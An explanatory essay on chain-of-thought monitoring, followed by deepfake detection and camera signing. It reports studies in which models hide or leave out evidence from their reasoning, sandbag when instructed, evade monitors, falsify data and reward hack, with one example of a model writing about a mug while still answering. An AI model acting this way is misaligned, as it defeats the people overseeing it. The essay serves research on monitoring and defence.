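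The 13 reasoning models tested followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their traces. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding does not explain the failures. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control declined when models reasoned for longer or had more post-training. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

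OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that cannot follow simple instructions about its reasoning may also be unable to disguise it. But the company did not know why models had so little control over their reasoning, or whether this would remain true of more capable models.

The system card, published six months later, reports a sharp rise:

| Model | Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed the instruction |
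|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These percentages cover only question-answering tasks and traces of this length, so they are not comparable with the range from March. The comparison between the three models is sounder because it uses traces of similar length. Longer traces are harder to control, and Astra tends to write shorter ones, which would otherwise raise its score. The UK institute also found an increase in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra, although control was still much weaker over long stretches of reasoning.

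Unlike earlier models, Astra gained control during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause but is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. It found that control rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning.

One of its examples shows both abilities at once. Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. In its trace, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, and then it answered correctly, so a monitor could not have found what led to the answer by reading that trace.

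Earlier models may also have had more control over their written reasoning than they showed. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, studied how several open models begin their reasoning. Qwen3-32B gave "Okay" a 99.9% probability of being its first word, and still gave it 99.4% when instructed how to write. Starting with "Okay" already breaks an instruction to use only capital letters.

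When the researchers then prevented the model from starting with "Okay" or "Alright", its average compliance across eight kinds of instruction rose from 8% to 25%. It rose to 49% when the prompt also included an example of a compliant trace. Much of the model's apparent inability to comply came from its fixed way of starting, which hid the ability as a low sampling temperature can hide learned variety.

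But control over written reasoning involves more than one skill. Steering the first words of a trace mainly helped models follow instructions to add something or change the style, and helped less consistently with instructions to leave something out. Among twelve models, those better at adding and restyling tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out. They also tended to be easier to monitor, while models better at leaving things out were often harder to monitor. Twelve models are too few to settle the matter, but the difference makes sense because a model that can number its sentences can't necessarily hide a plan.

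An overall control score can therefore exaggerate the danger to monitoring. This objection is weaker for Astra, because its control rose for all eight types of instruction that OpenAI tested.

### When the evidence is missing from the trace

The most direct way to test a model's habits is to give it ordinary tasks without encouraging it to hide anything. When OpenAI did this, a monitor that read only the chain of thought was less accurate on Astra than on Sol for most trace lengths. The main reason was that Astra wrote shorter traces, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also wrote empty or nearly empty traces more often.

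Much of the gap closed when Astra wrote more, but some remained. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its trace gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion. In a set of coding tasks, Astra described workarounds that broke the rules in milder language than Sol did. OpenAI does not regard this wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but the evidence is just as hard for a monitor to find if the model leaves it out from habit.

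Reading the actions as well did not fully make up for the loss. Action-only monitors were more accurate on Astra than on Sol, but full-context monitors, the kind the company uses in practice, were generally less accurate on Astra.

In another test, researchers told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous subjects and to avoid being caught. A monitor that read only the chain of thought, looking specifically for sandbagging, caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. With a catch rate of about 10%, the risk in the example above is still 1.8% after a clean trace, barely less than before anyone read it. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

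In a test that had Astra attack a decoy computer system, mentioning a CoT-only monitor made the attack harder to detect from the chain of thought, even without an instruction to evade. A full-context monitor still caught every successful attack because the actions were so incriminating.

In the tests, Astra showed no sign of being able to conceal the reasoning it needs inside text about something else. Researchers gave it secret maths problems to solve while programming, each of which took it at least 1,000 tokens. A full-context monitor detected this every time. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that does not require written reasoning.

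That limit may be less protective than it sounds. An agent might need thousands of tokens to rewrite a program but none to decide to skip a safety check. The trace would then contain real reasoning about the program and nothing about the check. The protection depends on whether the misbehaviour itself requires written reasoning, and fewer kinds will require it as models do more without writing.

OpenAI acknowledges in its public summary, *Safety overview* (2026), that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, but stresses that the findings are "largely based on adversarial evaluations", meaning tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. This qualification matters because a model that can hide something when asked may never do so unasked. But the tests without such instructions also found a decline, so the instructions cannot explain all of it.

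OpenAI adds that Astra misbehaves less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Less misbehaviour lowers the risk that a clean trace hides some, but a drop in the monitor's catch rate can outweigh that. If misbehaviour fell from 2% to 1% of tasks while the catch rate fell from 90% to 40%, the risk after a clean trace would triple, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

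A drop in the number of flags is also ambiguous, because the number would halve if the model misbehaved half as often or if the monitor caught half as much of the same amount of misbehavior. To the extent that the flags depended on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because the model became harder to monitor.

Evidence from actions does not depend on what a model writes about its intentions. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, in 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's tests at Astra's two highest reasoning settings, Astra wrote that it was probably being tested. Apollo therefore does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about how Astra would behave outside a test.

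### Correct answers with invalid steps

A trace can be a poor guide to a model's reasoning even if the model has no reason to hide anything. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using computer-generated school maths problems. A typical problem states how many animals live in a marsh and how many organs each animal has, and asks for a total. A program can check every line of a model's reasoning against the quantities that step should use, which is rarely possible with ordinary text.

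The researchers trained small language models from scratch on valid solutions to problems that needed up to 15 operations. On new problems of this size, correct answers almost always came with valid reasoning traces. On problems that needed 23 operations, 58% of answers were correct, and 31.6% of those had an invalid trace.

More than half of the invalid traces had correct arithmetic and followed the required format, but used the wrong quantities. For example, a step might use the number of manatees in a marsh where it needed the number of glands in a manatee. If both numbers were 21, the result would still be right. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would not notice the mistake.

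In another experiment, the researchers trained models on problems paired with solutions to different problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range. They solved nearly all of those with up to four operations, but only about 20% of those with fifteen, little better than the 15% they could have scored by always answering zero. They must have solved the easy problems without using the content of the written steps. This fits the argument that only sufficiently long calculations have to pass through the text.

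These models had 124 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant, and the gap between correct answers and valid traces appeared only on problems harder than those in training. The 31.6% is therefore not an estimate for Astra or any similar model. Puduppully and colleagues also did not measure how the models reached their answers, so an invalid trace does not show that the hidden calculation was wrong.

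A monitor also does not always need a valid trace. If a model writes that it plans to cheat, the monitor can catch it even if the rest of the reasoning is full of mistakes. Invalid steps are a bigger problem when someone reads a trace to learn why a model gave a particular answer, especially on unfamiliar tasks, where the written explanation may be wrong even when the answer is right.

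## How does training change written reasoning without anyone intending it?

Puduppully and colleagues deliberately paired maths problems with the wrong solutions, and their models learned to write reasoning that had nothing to do with their answers. Companies that train commercial models can also make written reasoning less useful to a monitor without meaning to, in at least four ways. A model's training data can include documents about monitoring, which it may learn from, and reasoning written by earlier models, which it may imitate. A reward for good-looking answers can also affect the reasoning, and a programming error can apply a reward to the reasoning itself.

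None of the four directly removes a model's need to write out long calculations. They mainly change what it tends to mention and how well it can control what it writes, so they matter most for misbehaviour that takes little reasoning.

### Documents about monitoring

Language models learn facts as well as style from their training data, and the public web now contains many papers and forum posts about chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring. *Training on documents about monitoring leads to CoT obfuscation* (Haskins, Chughtai and Engels, 2026) found that models trained on texts describing a monitor wrote reasoning that was less legible to that monitor. The inheritance is looser than when a face swap carries over a pulse, because the model learns about monitoring from the texts instead of reproducing a pattern in them.

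The models had far more concentrated exposure to such texts than ordinary training data would give them, and the monitor was probably simpler than the best ones in real use. Haskins and colleagues therefore present the result as a demonstration of what can happen, not as evidence that today's models are likely to behave this way.

They also could not establish how much of the effect came from what the models had learned about the monitor. The models may instead have learned to avoid a topic. A monitor loses the same evidence either way, but the explanations lead to different predictions. A model that has learned to avoid a topic should do so whether or not it expects anyone to read its reasoning. A model that responds to what it knows about monitors might change its reasoning again after learning about a new one.

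Later work reversed the effect. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reproduced one of these models, based on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and trained it for another 700 steps. They rewarded reasoning that makes the model's own answer easier to predict. For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an answer. The training program then calculates how probable an answer is after its own trace, and how probable it is on average after all the traces for that prompt:

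reward = log(probability after its own trace / average probability after all traces) / length of the answer in tokens

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average of the four is 0.3, and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the answer had a probability of 0.3 after every trace, the reward would be zero, because the trace would not help predict the answer.

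A model could also earn this reward with a private code, for example by starting with "Okay" whenever it was about to lie. To discourage this, the training penalises the model when a given trace starts leading to different answers. The training does not use a monitor's verdicts, so the model gets no feedback on what a particular monitor looks for.

Anwar and colleagues tested the model on 200 new scenarios in which it dealt with customers. When the product had a defect, the model could disclose it, refuse to answer or falsely deny it:

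| | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that falsely denied the defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Answers that disclosed the defect | 17.3% | 74.6% |
| False denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Before the further training, about 34% of the answers about defective products were false denials that the monitor missed. Afterwards, less than 2% were. Most of this improvement came from better detection. If the model had lied as often as before but the monitor had caught 93.1% of the false denials, the figure would have been about 4%. If the model had lied less but been no easier to monitor, it would have been about 15%.

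The repair was incomplete, since the original model had falsely denied a defect in only 0.7% of cases. Anwar and colleagues also used the method on models without such a problem, and monitors then predicted more accurately from the reasoning whether an answer would be unsafe. But they tested whether the method restores lost monitorability only on models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It may work less well on a commercial model whose reasoning has become less informative for unknown reasons, and further training of another kind could undo the gain.

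### Reasoning written by earlier models

Developers often teach a model to reason by giving it examples of reasoning. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), developers commonly fine-tune a model on long chains of thought, then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Existing models are a convenient source of these examples, because few people would write out thousands of tokens of reasoning for every problem.

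The new model, or student, learns these traces with the ordinary next-token loss, which pushes it to match the length of the earlier model's traces, their common phrases and how often they mention something. If this earlier model, or teacher, often relies on hints in its prompts but mentions them only 40% of the time, a student that also relies on the hints fits its training data best by mentioning them 40% of the time too, because the loss doesn't count the teacher's omissions as errors.

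Selecting traces by their final answers would not solve this problem. A trace that leaves out an important step but ends with the right answer would still pass. Training on it might even teach the student to do the missing step internally, since the student has to predict the right answer from text that omits it.

This explains how omissions could pass from one model to another, but it is partly conjecture. The evidence is stronger for a related trait, a model's ability to control its written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this ability. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in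 which student models became more controllable after training on the traces of a more controllable teacher.

A model with more control does not necessarily reveal less, so Yong and colleagues tested the connection by fine-tuning an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on mathematical reasoning that another model had restyled. The training examples had nothing to do with evading a monitor. They then gave the model a hidden side task alongside its main task and checked whether a monitor could find evidence of the side task in the chain of thought.

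The monitorability score multiplies the share of side tasks the monitor caught by the share of clean traces it correctly passed, so a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Model and instruction | Average monitorability |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned model, not told to hide anything | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned model, told to hide the side task | 0.22 |

If the monitor correctly passed 95% of clean traces from both models, it would have caught about 99% of the original model's side tasks and 72% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model also wrote shorter traces, but this does not explain the whole drop, because it was harder to monitor even when traces were of similar length.

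Monitorability dropped less when the side task required written reasoning. The fine-tuned model's monitorability was 0.16 below the original model's on physics questions it could answer without a chain of thought, and 0.07 below on questions for which it needed one. The pattern was similar for a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, working as an agent, whose side tasks were easier to detect when they took more steps.

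Asking the fine-tuned model to be open about side tasks or outside influences on its answers restored much of the lost monitorability. Its score returned to about the original model's level on one set of questions and exceeded that level on another. The fine-tuning had therefore changed what the model wrote by default, but the model could still write informative traces. However, a developer who relies on such a request has to trust the model to follow it even when the trace would reveal misbehaviour.

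These experiments show that training on reasoning in a new style can change what a model reveals, and that control can pass from teacher to student. They do not show that a teacher's omissions pass on too. Yong and colleagues set out to build an unusually controllable model, so traces from an ordinary teacher may have a weaker effect. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by training two students on one teacher's traces, removing the traces with known omissions from one student's data, and comparing what the students leave out.

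Better pretraining makes the problem worse. Wang and colleagues found that base models that predict text better (those with lower perplexity) can do more reasoning without writing it down. Training to match data, which led speech generators to reproduce breathing sounds, may therefore also reduce how much a language model needs to write. Wang and colleagues call control and unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

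### Rewards for answers that spill over into reasoning

In 2025, OpenAI showed that penalising a model whenever a monitor finds bad behaviour in its chain of thought can teach the model to hide that behaviour from the monitor. The company proposed that developers train only against monitors that read the output but not the chain of thought. Training would then not directly reward a model for making its reasoning look innocent.

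Drori and colleagues found that this precaution is not enough. Their ICLR 2026 paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, describes two ways that training on the output alone can still make the reasoning look safe.

One cause of these unintended changes is generalisation. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes a sentence less likely in one can make it less likely in the other. Suppose a programming model often ends its answers with "I wrote the expected results directly into the program". If a monitor penalises this admission in answers, the model may learn to leave it out of its reasoning too, while still cheating in the same way.

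Training can also change written reasoning because each token depends on the tokens before it. The answer comes after the chain of thought, so a model that has just written openly about a shortcut is more likely to mention it in the answer. If reinforcement learning penalizes that answer, it makes the whole sequence less likely, including the open reasoning. Sequences with safe-looking reasoning receive fewer penalties and become more common.

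Suppose a model always takes a shortcut and mentions it in half of its reasoning traces. Its answer reveals the shortcut 60% of the time when the trace mentions it and 20% of the time when the trace omits it. A monitor reads only the answers and penalises those that reveal the shortcut, so 40% of the traces that mention it and 80% of those that omit it escape a penalty. If the next version of the model imitated only the unpenalised examples, 67% of its traces would omit the shortcut. After two more rounds at the same rates, 89% would omit it, although the model would still take the shortcut every time and no monitor would have read its reasoning.

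Real reinforcement learning changes probabilities more gradually, but in the same direction. Some traces look safe because the model is doing the task properly, and making those more common improves its behaviour. The harm comes from rewarding answers that only look safe, which happens because the training program cannot distinguish a silent shortcut from honest work.

Drori and colleagues introduced a mitigation for each mechanism. In principle, a developer can limit generalisation from answers to reasoning by using a separate network for each, so that training one does not change the other. To keep a penalty on the answer from discouraging open reasoning, the developer can apply it only to the answer's tokens, while still using task success to improve the reasoning. The paper's mitigations achieved a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training, so developers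 may not have to give up much of one to protect the other.

The effect may also spread beyond the training tasks. Anwar and colleagues cite Hadida and others (2026), who found that when rewards on outputs led models to obscure their reasoning, the models also obscured it on new tasks. A developer who checks only the training tasks could therefore underestimate the problem.

### Rewards that reach the reasoning itself

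Training puts stronger pressure on written reasoning when the program that calculates the reward can read the chain of thought. Most large developers try to avoid this, but a reinforcement learning run combines many kinds of task, each with its own reward code. If the code for one task passes the reasoning to the grader along with the answer, the model can be penalized for what it wrote while thinking.

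Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

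Suspicious features rose by 26%, but someone who only counted the terms would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. Suppose shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260 in a fixed number of tasks. The number the model took silently would then have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. On that assumption, use of the terms fell much more than the number of shortcuts mentioned, perhaps because the model described many of them in fewer or milder words.

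Even a monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the written reasoning would have caught 88.8% of all shortcuts at the start of training and 63.6% at the end. If 2% of tasks involved a shortcut and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the chance that an unflagged task involved a shortcut would have risen from 0.2% to 0.7%.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. If the grader still penalised shortcuts in the output, the comparison also suggests that any effect of that penalty on the reasoning was too weak to notice. One small run can't show how strong either effect would be in a production model, which trains for longer on a wider range of tasks.

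Developers also deliberately reward some properties of reasoning without wanting all the consequences. Long chains of thought cost more to generate, so a company may reward shorter ones. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B this way, another model's scores for how complete and readable its traces were fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. The reward for predictable answers then recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, so some of the missing information had evidently taken few words to express.

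Repair was harder when a model had been trained against a monitor. Anwar and colleagues also tried to repair a programming model that they had trained to pass visible tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. Before the repair, the model cheated in 86.3% of its solutions, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of these cases. After further training, the model cheated in 26.6% of its solutions, and the monitor caught 37.4% of these cases but still missed most of them.

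### How much harm have the accidents done?

Similar accidents have also affected commercial models. Anthropic disclosed in its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said the error was limited to operating a computer through its screen, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of its training.

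Critics argue that such errors make a clean trace less trustworthy, because the model may have learned to leave out its intent to misbehave. They also worry that Anthropic had already found one error and still missed another that affected many more episodes. They think a check of 100 random episodes would probably have revealed the larger one. With 8% of episodes affected, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them 99.98% of the time, although the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem. The earlier error affected fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, so the same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of including an affected episode.

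Showing a grader the chain of thought does not necessarily change a model's reasoning. A program that rewards only a correctly completed spreadsheet will give the same reward whether or not it also receives the chain of thought. One defender of Anthropic made this argument about the tasks in question. The critics replied that the grader may have been another language model instructed to judge the AI's conduct as well as its results. Such a grader could easily penalise a stated plan to cheat, even if its main job was to check whether the task was complete. Developers can test for this by changing only the reasoning in an episode and seeing whether the reward changes.

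The critics do not blame the accidents for most of the problem. One of them guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, mainly because of spillover. Claude sometimes reasons in its answers too, and a model that does not clearly separate its answers from its chain of thought may apply what it learned about the answers to the chain of thought. The critics also acknowledge that Anthropic did not rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring when it assessed its models' risks, so the accidents did little to weaken that assessment.

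OpenAI has had similar accidents. Its policy is not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it found, using a new automated system, that it had done so in some training runs for models it had already released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of its smaller or faster models. OpenAI's analyses showed no clear reduction in monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

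The OpenAI result is better evidence of limited harm than the argument about Anthropic's tasks, because OpenAI looked for changes in the models. It is also compatible with Google's result. Google's run penalised the behaviour that a monitor is meant to detect, so the model could often avoid the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut. A grader that sees the reasoning but mostly rewards correct answers creates much less pressure to omit shortcuts from the reasoning. The percentage of exposed episodes is therefore a poor measure of the damage unless we also know what the grader rewarded.

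An accident in one model could still affect later ones. If a developer uses an affected model's traces to teach its successor how to reason, the successor may inherit omissions that the penalty caused. Nobody has demonstrated this in a commercial model, but if it happens, the developer would have to replace those traces as well as correct the reward code before the next training run.

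## How can one check that a feature is still missing?

OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability after its grading accidents, but such a result is informative only if the search was large enough to detect a loss. Medical researchers have a rule for estimating how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has had it, and the same rule applies here. Suppose a tester checks n generated items and none has the feature. If the true share with the feature is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the tester can be 95% confident that the share is below 3/n.

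Suppose that 90% of real videos have a measurable pulse, and a newsroom wants a detected pulse to have a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of "real". At most 0.9% of fakes may then have a pulse. If none of n tested fakes has one, the upper bound on that rate is about 3/n, so the newsroom needs about 333 fakes. With 100 fakes and no pulses, it could justify a ratio of only 30. If one fake does have a pulse, the upper bound rises to about 4.74/n, and the newsroom needs about 527 fakes.

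The rule applies only if the samples are independent. If all 333 fakes came from the same 12 driver videos, the newsroom might learn little more from them than from 12 fakes. The upper bound for 12 clean samples is 22%, which justifies a ratio of only 4.

A count of zero also depends on how well the test finds the feature. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the search for side effects was, as well as how many patients took part. Heavy compression could have hidden a pulse in all 333 fakes. The tester should compress real videos the same way and check that the program still finds a pulse in about 90% of them.

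The result covers only the generators that supplied the samples. Drug safety researchers also apply the rule to subgroups such as age groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and testers can apply it to each generator separately. If the 333 fakes came equally from seven generators, each would have about 48 samples and an upper bound of about 6%. Averages can hide differences between generators. In Zhou and Wang's audit, one image detector had an overall AUC of 0.692, but its AUC for single generators ranged from 0.408 to 0.931.

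If the newsroom computes a separate 95% bound for each of 20 generators, at least one could easily be wrong, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, the newsroom would need about 666 clean samples from each generator instead of 333.

### Controls that show what a detector measures

Even thousands of clean samples prove little if the detector responds to something other than the feature. In *Pulse or Provenance?*, Harraq and Aldwairi recommend controls for pulse detectors, most of which also work for other features.

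**Identical format and sampling.** Testers should save real and generated items in the same way and take the same amount of material from the same part of each. This exposes detectors that rely on file formats, lengths or recording habits. When Harraq and Aldwairi used the first 160 frames of every video in FaceForensics++, their detector's AUC was 0.694. It rose to 0.901 when they took frames from anywhere in the real videos but only the first frames of the fakes. In their main collection, however, requiring 160 frames excluded 43% of the faces animated to match speech, so the results do not cover the shortest fakes.

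For text, testers need to run every cleaning step on both human and machine texts. Xia and colleagues removed web addresses and emojis from human texts, and bullet points and openings such as "Certainly!" from machine texts. They describe standardising punctuation only for the human texts. If curly quotation marks then remained only in the machine texts, a detector could learn to look for those.

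One check is to train a detector on **an area where the feature cannot occur**, such as a background, which has no pulse, or an overexposed sky, which has no sensor fingerprint. If it works as well as a detector trained on an area where the feature can occur, some other difference is enough to separate the classes. This shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the original detector uses it. Testers can also compare frequencies, since a heartbeat should appear between 0.7 and 4 cycles per second and not mainly above that range.

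To find out whether a detector uses a feature, testers can add the feature to fakes and remove it from real items without retraining the detector. If the verdicts hardly change, the detector does not depend on the feature. Removing anything can disturb a detector, so testers should also remove an irrelevant feature of the same size for comparison. When Harraq and Aldwairi removed the heart-rate frequencies from real videos, their simple colour-based detector called 3.7% of the videos fake. Removing equally wide bands of other frequencies had a larger effect, at 9.0% and 15.7%. Their detector based on RhythmFormer called 13.7% of the videos fake without the heart-rate frequencies, but only 5.1% and 1.4% without the other bands, so it did respond to something in the heart-rate range.

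A detector may have learned to recognize the source of its real training videos. If so, it will label genuine videos from elsewhere as fake. Testers can check for this without any fakes by running the detector on real videos from a new source. They should also make sure that nobody appears in both the training and test videos. A face swap involves two people, so both people in each test swap must be absent from the training data.

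Shuffling a video's frames removes the pulse signal, which depends on their order. A detector that still works afterwards must be using a property of single frames, such as sharpness or average colour. If it stops working, it may still be relying on flicker rather than a pulse, since flicker also depends on frame order. Shuffling alone would not have exposed Harraq and Aldwairi's colour-based detector. For a sensor fingerprint, an examiner can instead shift the reference pattern by a few pixels, which should destroy any genuine match.

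### Which generators belong in the test

Testers worried that generators have inherited the feature should test the ones most likely to have done so. For text, they should include base models, whose output commercial detectors mostly classify as human-written. For photographs, they should include real pictures with a small generated edit and all other pixels unchanged, since these keep most of the camera's fingerprint.

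Tests of whether generated faces still lack a pulse should include face swaps made from sharp, lightly compressed driver videos, with sensor readings of the driver's pulse. A swap made from a driver video without a measurable pulse can't show whether the software preserves a pulse. Faces animated from a single photograph are a useful comparison. If the swaps have a pulse and the animated faces do not, the pulse probably came from the driver video.

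The test should also include models trained on other models' outputs, because they can learn a feature that was missing from the data their developers collected from people. For example, a company might remove all breaths from its speech recordings, then add training data from a speech synthesiser that produces breath sounds. The equivalent for chains of thought is a model that learned to reason from an earlier model's traces.

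Developers can change any of this with a new release. A better autoencoder may preserve more fine detail, different post-training may keep more of the base model's variety, and a new editing function may let users start from real photographs. Clean samples from the old version therefore do not count towards the 333 needed for the new one. For chains of thought, developers can also repeat a test such as CoT-Control as an early warning, because a model may become able to shape its reasoning on request before it starts hiding anything without being asked.

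It is easier to tell why a detector does worse in a retest if only one condition has changed. Xia and colleagues varied the prompting method, the model and the kind of text one at a time, so that each drop in accuracy had one likely cause.

Testers also need to repeat the test with different detector settings. When the noise-adding detector in Zhou and Wang's audit used very weak noise, real photos were on average more stable than the fakes from all seven generators. With the strongest noise, one version of the detector ranked the fakes from six of the seven generators as more stable than the photos.

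### Replacing the assumption

If a feature is no longer missing from fakes, researchers can look for finer structure in it, such as the timing of blood flow across the face. The new test needs the same controls and as many clean samples as the old one. The best fakes to start with are those that passed the old test, because the software that made them already preserves part of the signal.

Another option is to retrain a detector on each new generator. Its makers then have to estimate how well it will work on the next one. They can do this by leaving one kind of fake out of training at a time and testing the detector on it. A CLIP-based detector by Harraq and Aldwairi had an average AUC of 0.947 across 21 kinds of fakes left out in turn. But their CLIP detectors also labeled most of the real videos in FaceForensics++ as fake, so testers need to leave out a source of real videos as well as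 a generator.

Combining detectors does not necessarily help. Zhou and Wang averaged four scores and got an AUC of 0.782, while the best single score got 0.835, even though the detectors failed on different generators. For some generators, one of the scores tended to rate real content as more likely to be generated than the generated content was.

### How a camera signs a photo

Signed records avoid assumptions about what generators can learn. They depend instead on a secret key that a forger does not have. The most widely supported system comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, a standards body whose signed records are known as Content Credentials. When a camera uses the system, signing and checking a photo works roughly as follows:

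1. The camera calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel.
2. It combines the hash with statements about the photo, such as when and how it was made. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, calls the statements "assertions" and the combined record a "claim".
3. It signs the claim with its private key, which never leaves the device, and stores the signed record in the file.
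4. A viewer's program recalculates the hash and uses a matching public key to check the signature.
5. The program checks whether the signer is on C2PA's list of trusted signers.

A forger cannot copy the signature from a real photo to a generated one, because the hash would not match. A generator trained on millions of signed photos could not learn to sign either, since each signature depends on the exact file and the private key. A signature is therefore harder to forge than a sensor fingerprint, which an attacker can estimate from published photos and insert into a fake.

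A signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was real. The encyclopedia article *Content Credentials* describes a flaw in a Nikon camera that let users combine inauthentic images with authentic photos and still get a valid signature. Nikon revoked the certificates.

In September 2026, Apple (2026) introduced its own system, Apple Reference Image, and criticised others for signing a picture only after the camera's software has processed it. An attacker could feed the software false pixels before it signs. In Apple's system, the sensor signs the raw pixel values immediately. The phone also adds secure timestamps from before and after the photo, which narrow down when it was taken. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the user can later send this "digital negative" to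 Apple's servers, which check it, turn it into a viewable picture and sign the result.

Someone can still point a signing camera at a screen that shows a generated image. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection to Apple's system. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for photographed screens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the subject was three-dimensional, but covers only still images.

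### Why a missing signature proves little

Most real photos have no signature. Suppose that 2% of the real photos in circulation have a valid camera signature, that no fakes do, and that a picture is equally likely to be real or fake. An unsigned picture then has a 50.5% chance of being fake, barely above the 50% chance before checking. If 90% of real photos were signed, that chance would be 91%.

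A valid signature can be strong evidence that a picture is real, even while signatures are rare, if very few fakes have one. A signed picture would be 99.5% likely to be real if one fake in 10,000 had a valid signature, but only 67% likely if one in 100 did, perhaps because people photographed fakes on screens. Nobody knows the actual rate, and it could rise if signatures became valuable to forgers.

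Adoption is growing from a low level. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), 54 products from 31 companies, including both software and devices, had passed its conformance tests by May 2026. Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* credits Google's Pixel 10 phone with bringing signing to millions of people. Apple's system works only on the main camera of two iPhone 18 models, and users have to turn it on.

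On some phones, missing Content Credentials even suggested that a photo was real, so anyone who distrusted pictures without them would have distrusted the ordinary photos. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reports that Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added the credentials only to pictures with AI edits.

Signed files can also lose their records. The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight large social platforms, and all eight removed the marker, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube added a warning, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it.

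Platforms may also fail to act on the information they receive. For Indicator's March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. One reason, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, is that platforms read some companies' records and not others'. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's records but missed Google's, although both companies use the C2PA format.

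C2PA's advice on unsigned content is inconsistent. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust such content, and says they should assume nothing based only on whether a file has credentials. But in its deployment guidance, it advises caution with content whose credentials are "missing or invalid". These two cases should be treated differently, because an invalid record suggests that someone changed the file or its record after signing, while a missing record is normal for a real photo.

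### How to report a result

Once generators begin to reproduce a feature, its presence loses value as evidence before its absence does, so a detector's makers should report the two differently. A missing pulse can still count against a video, but a detected pulse should lead to "no conclusion" rather than "real", because some face-swap programs may preserve a pulse nearly every time and the examiner rarely knows which program a forger might have used.

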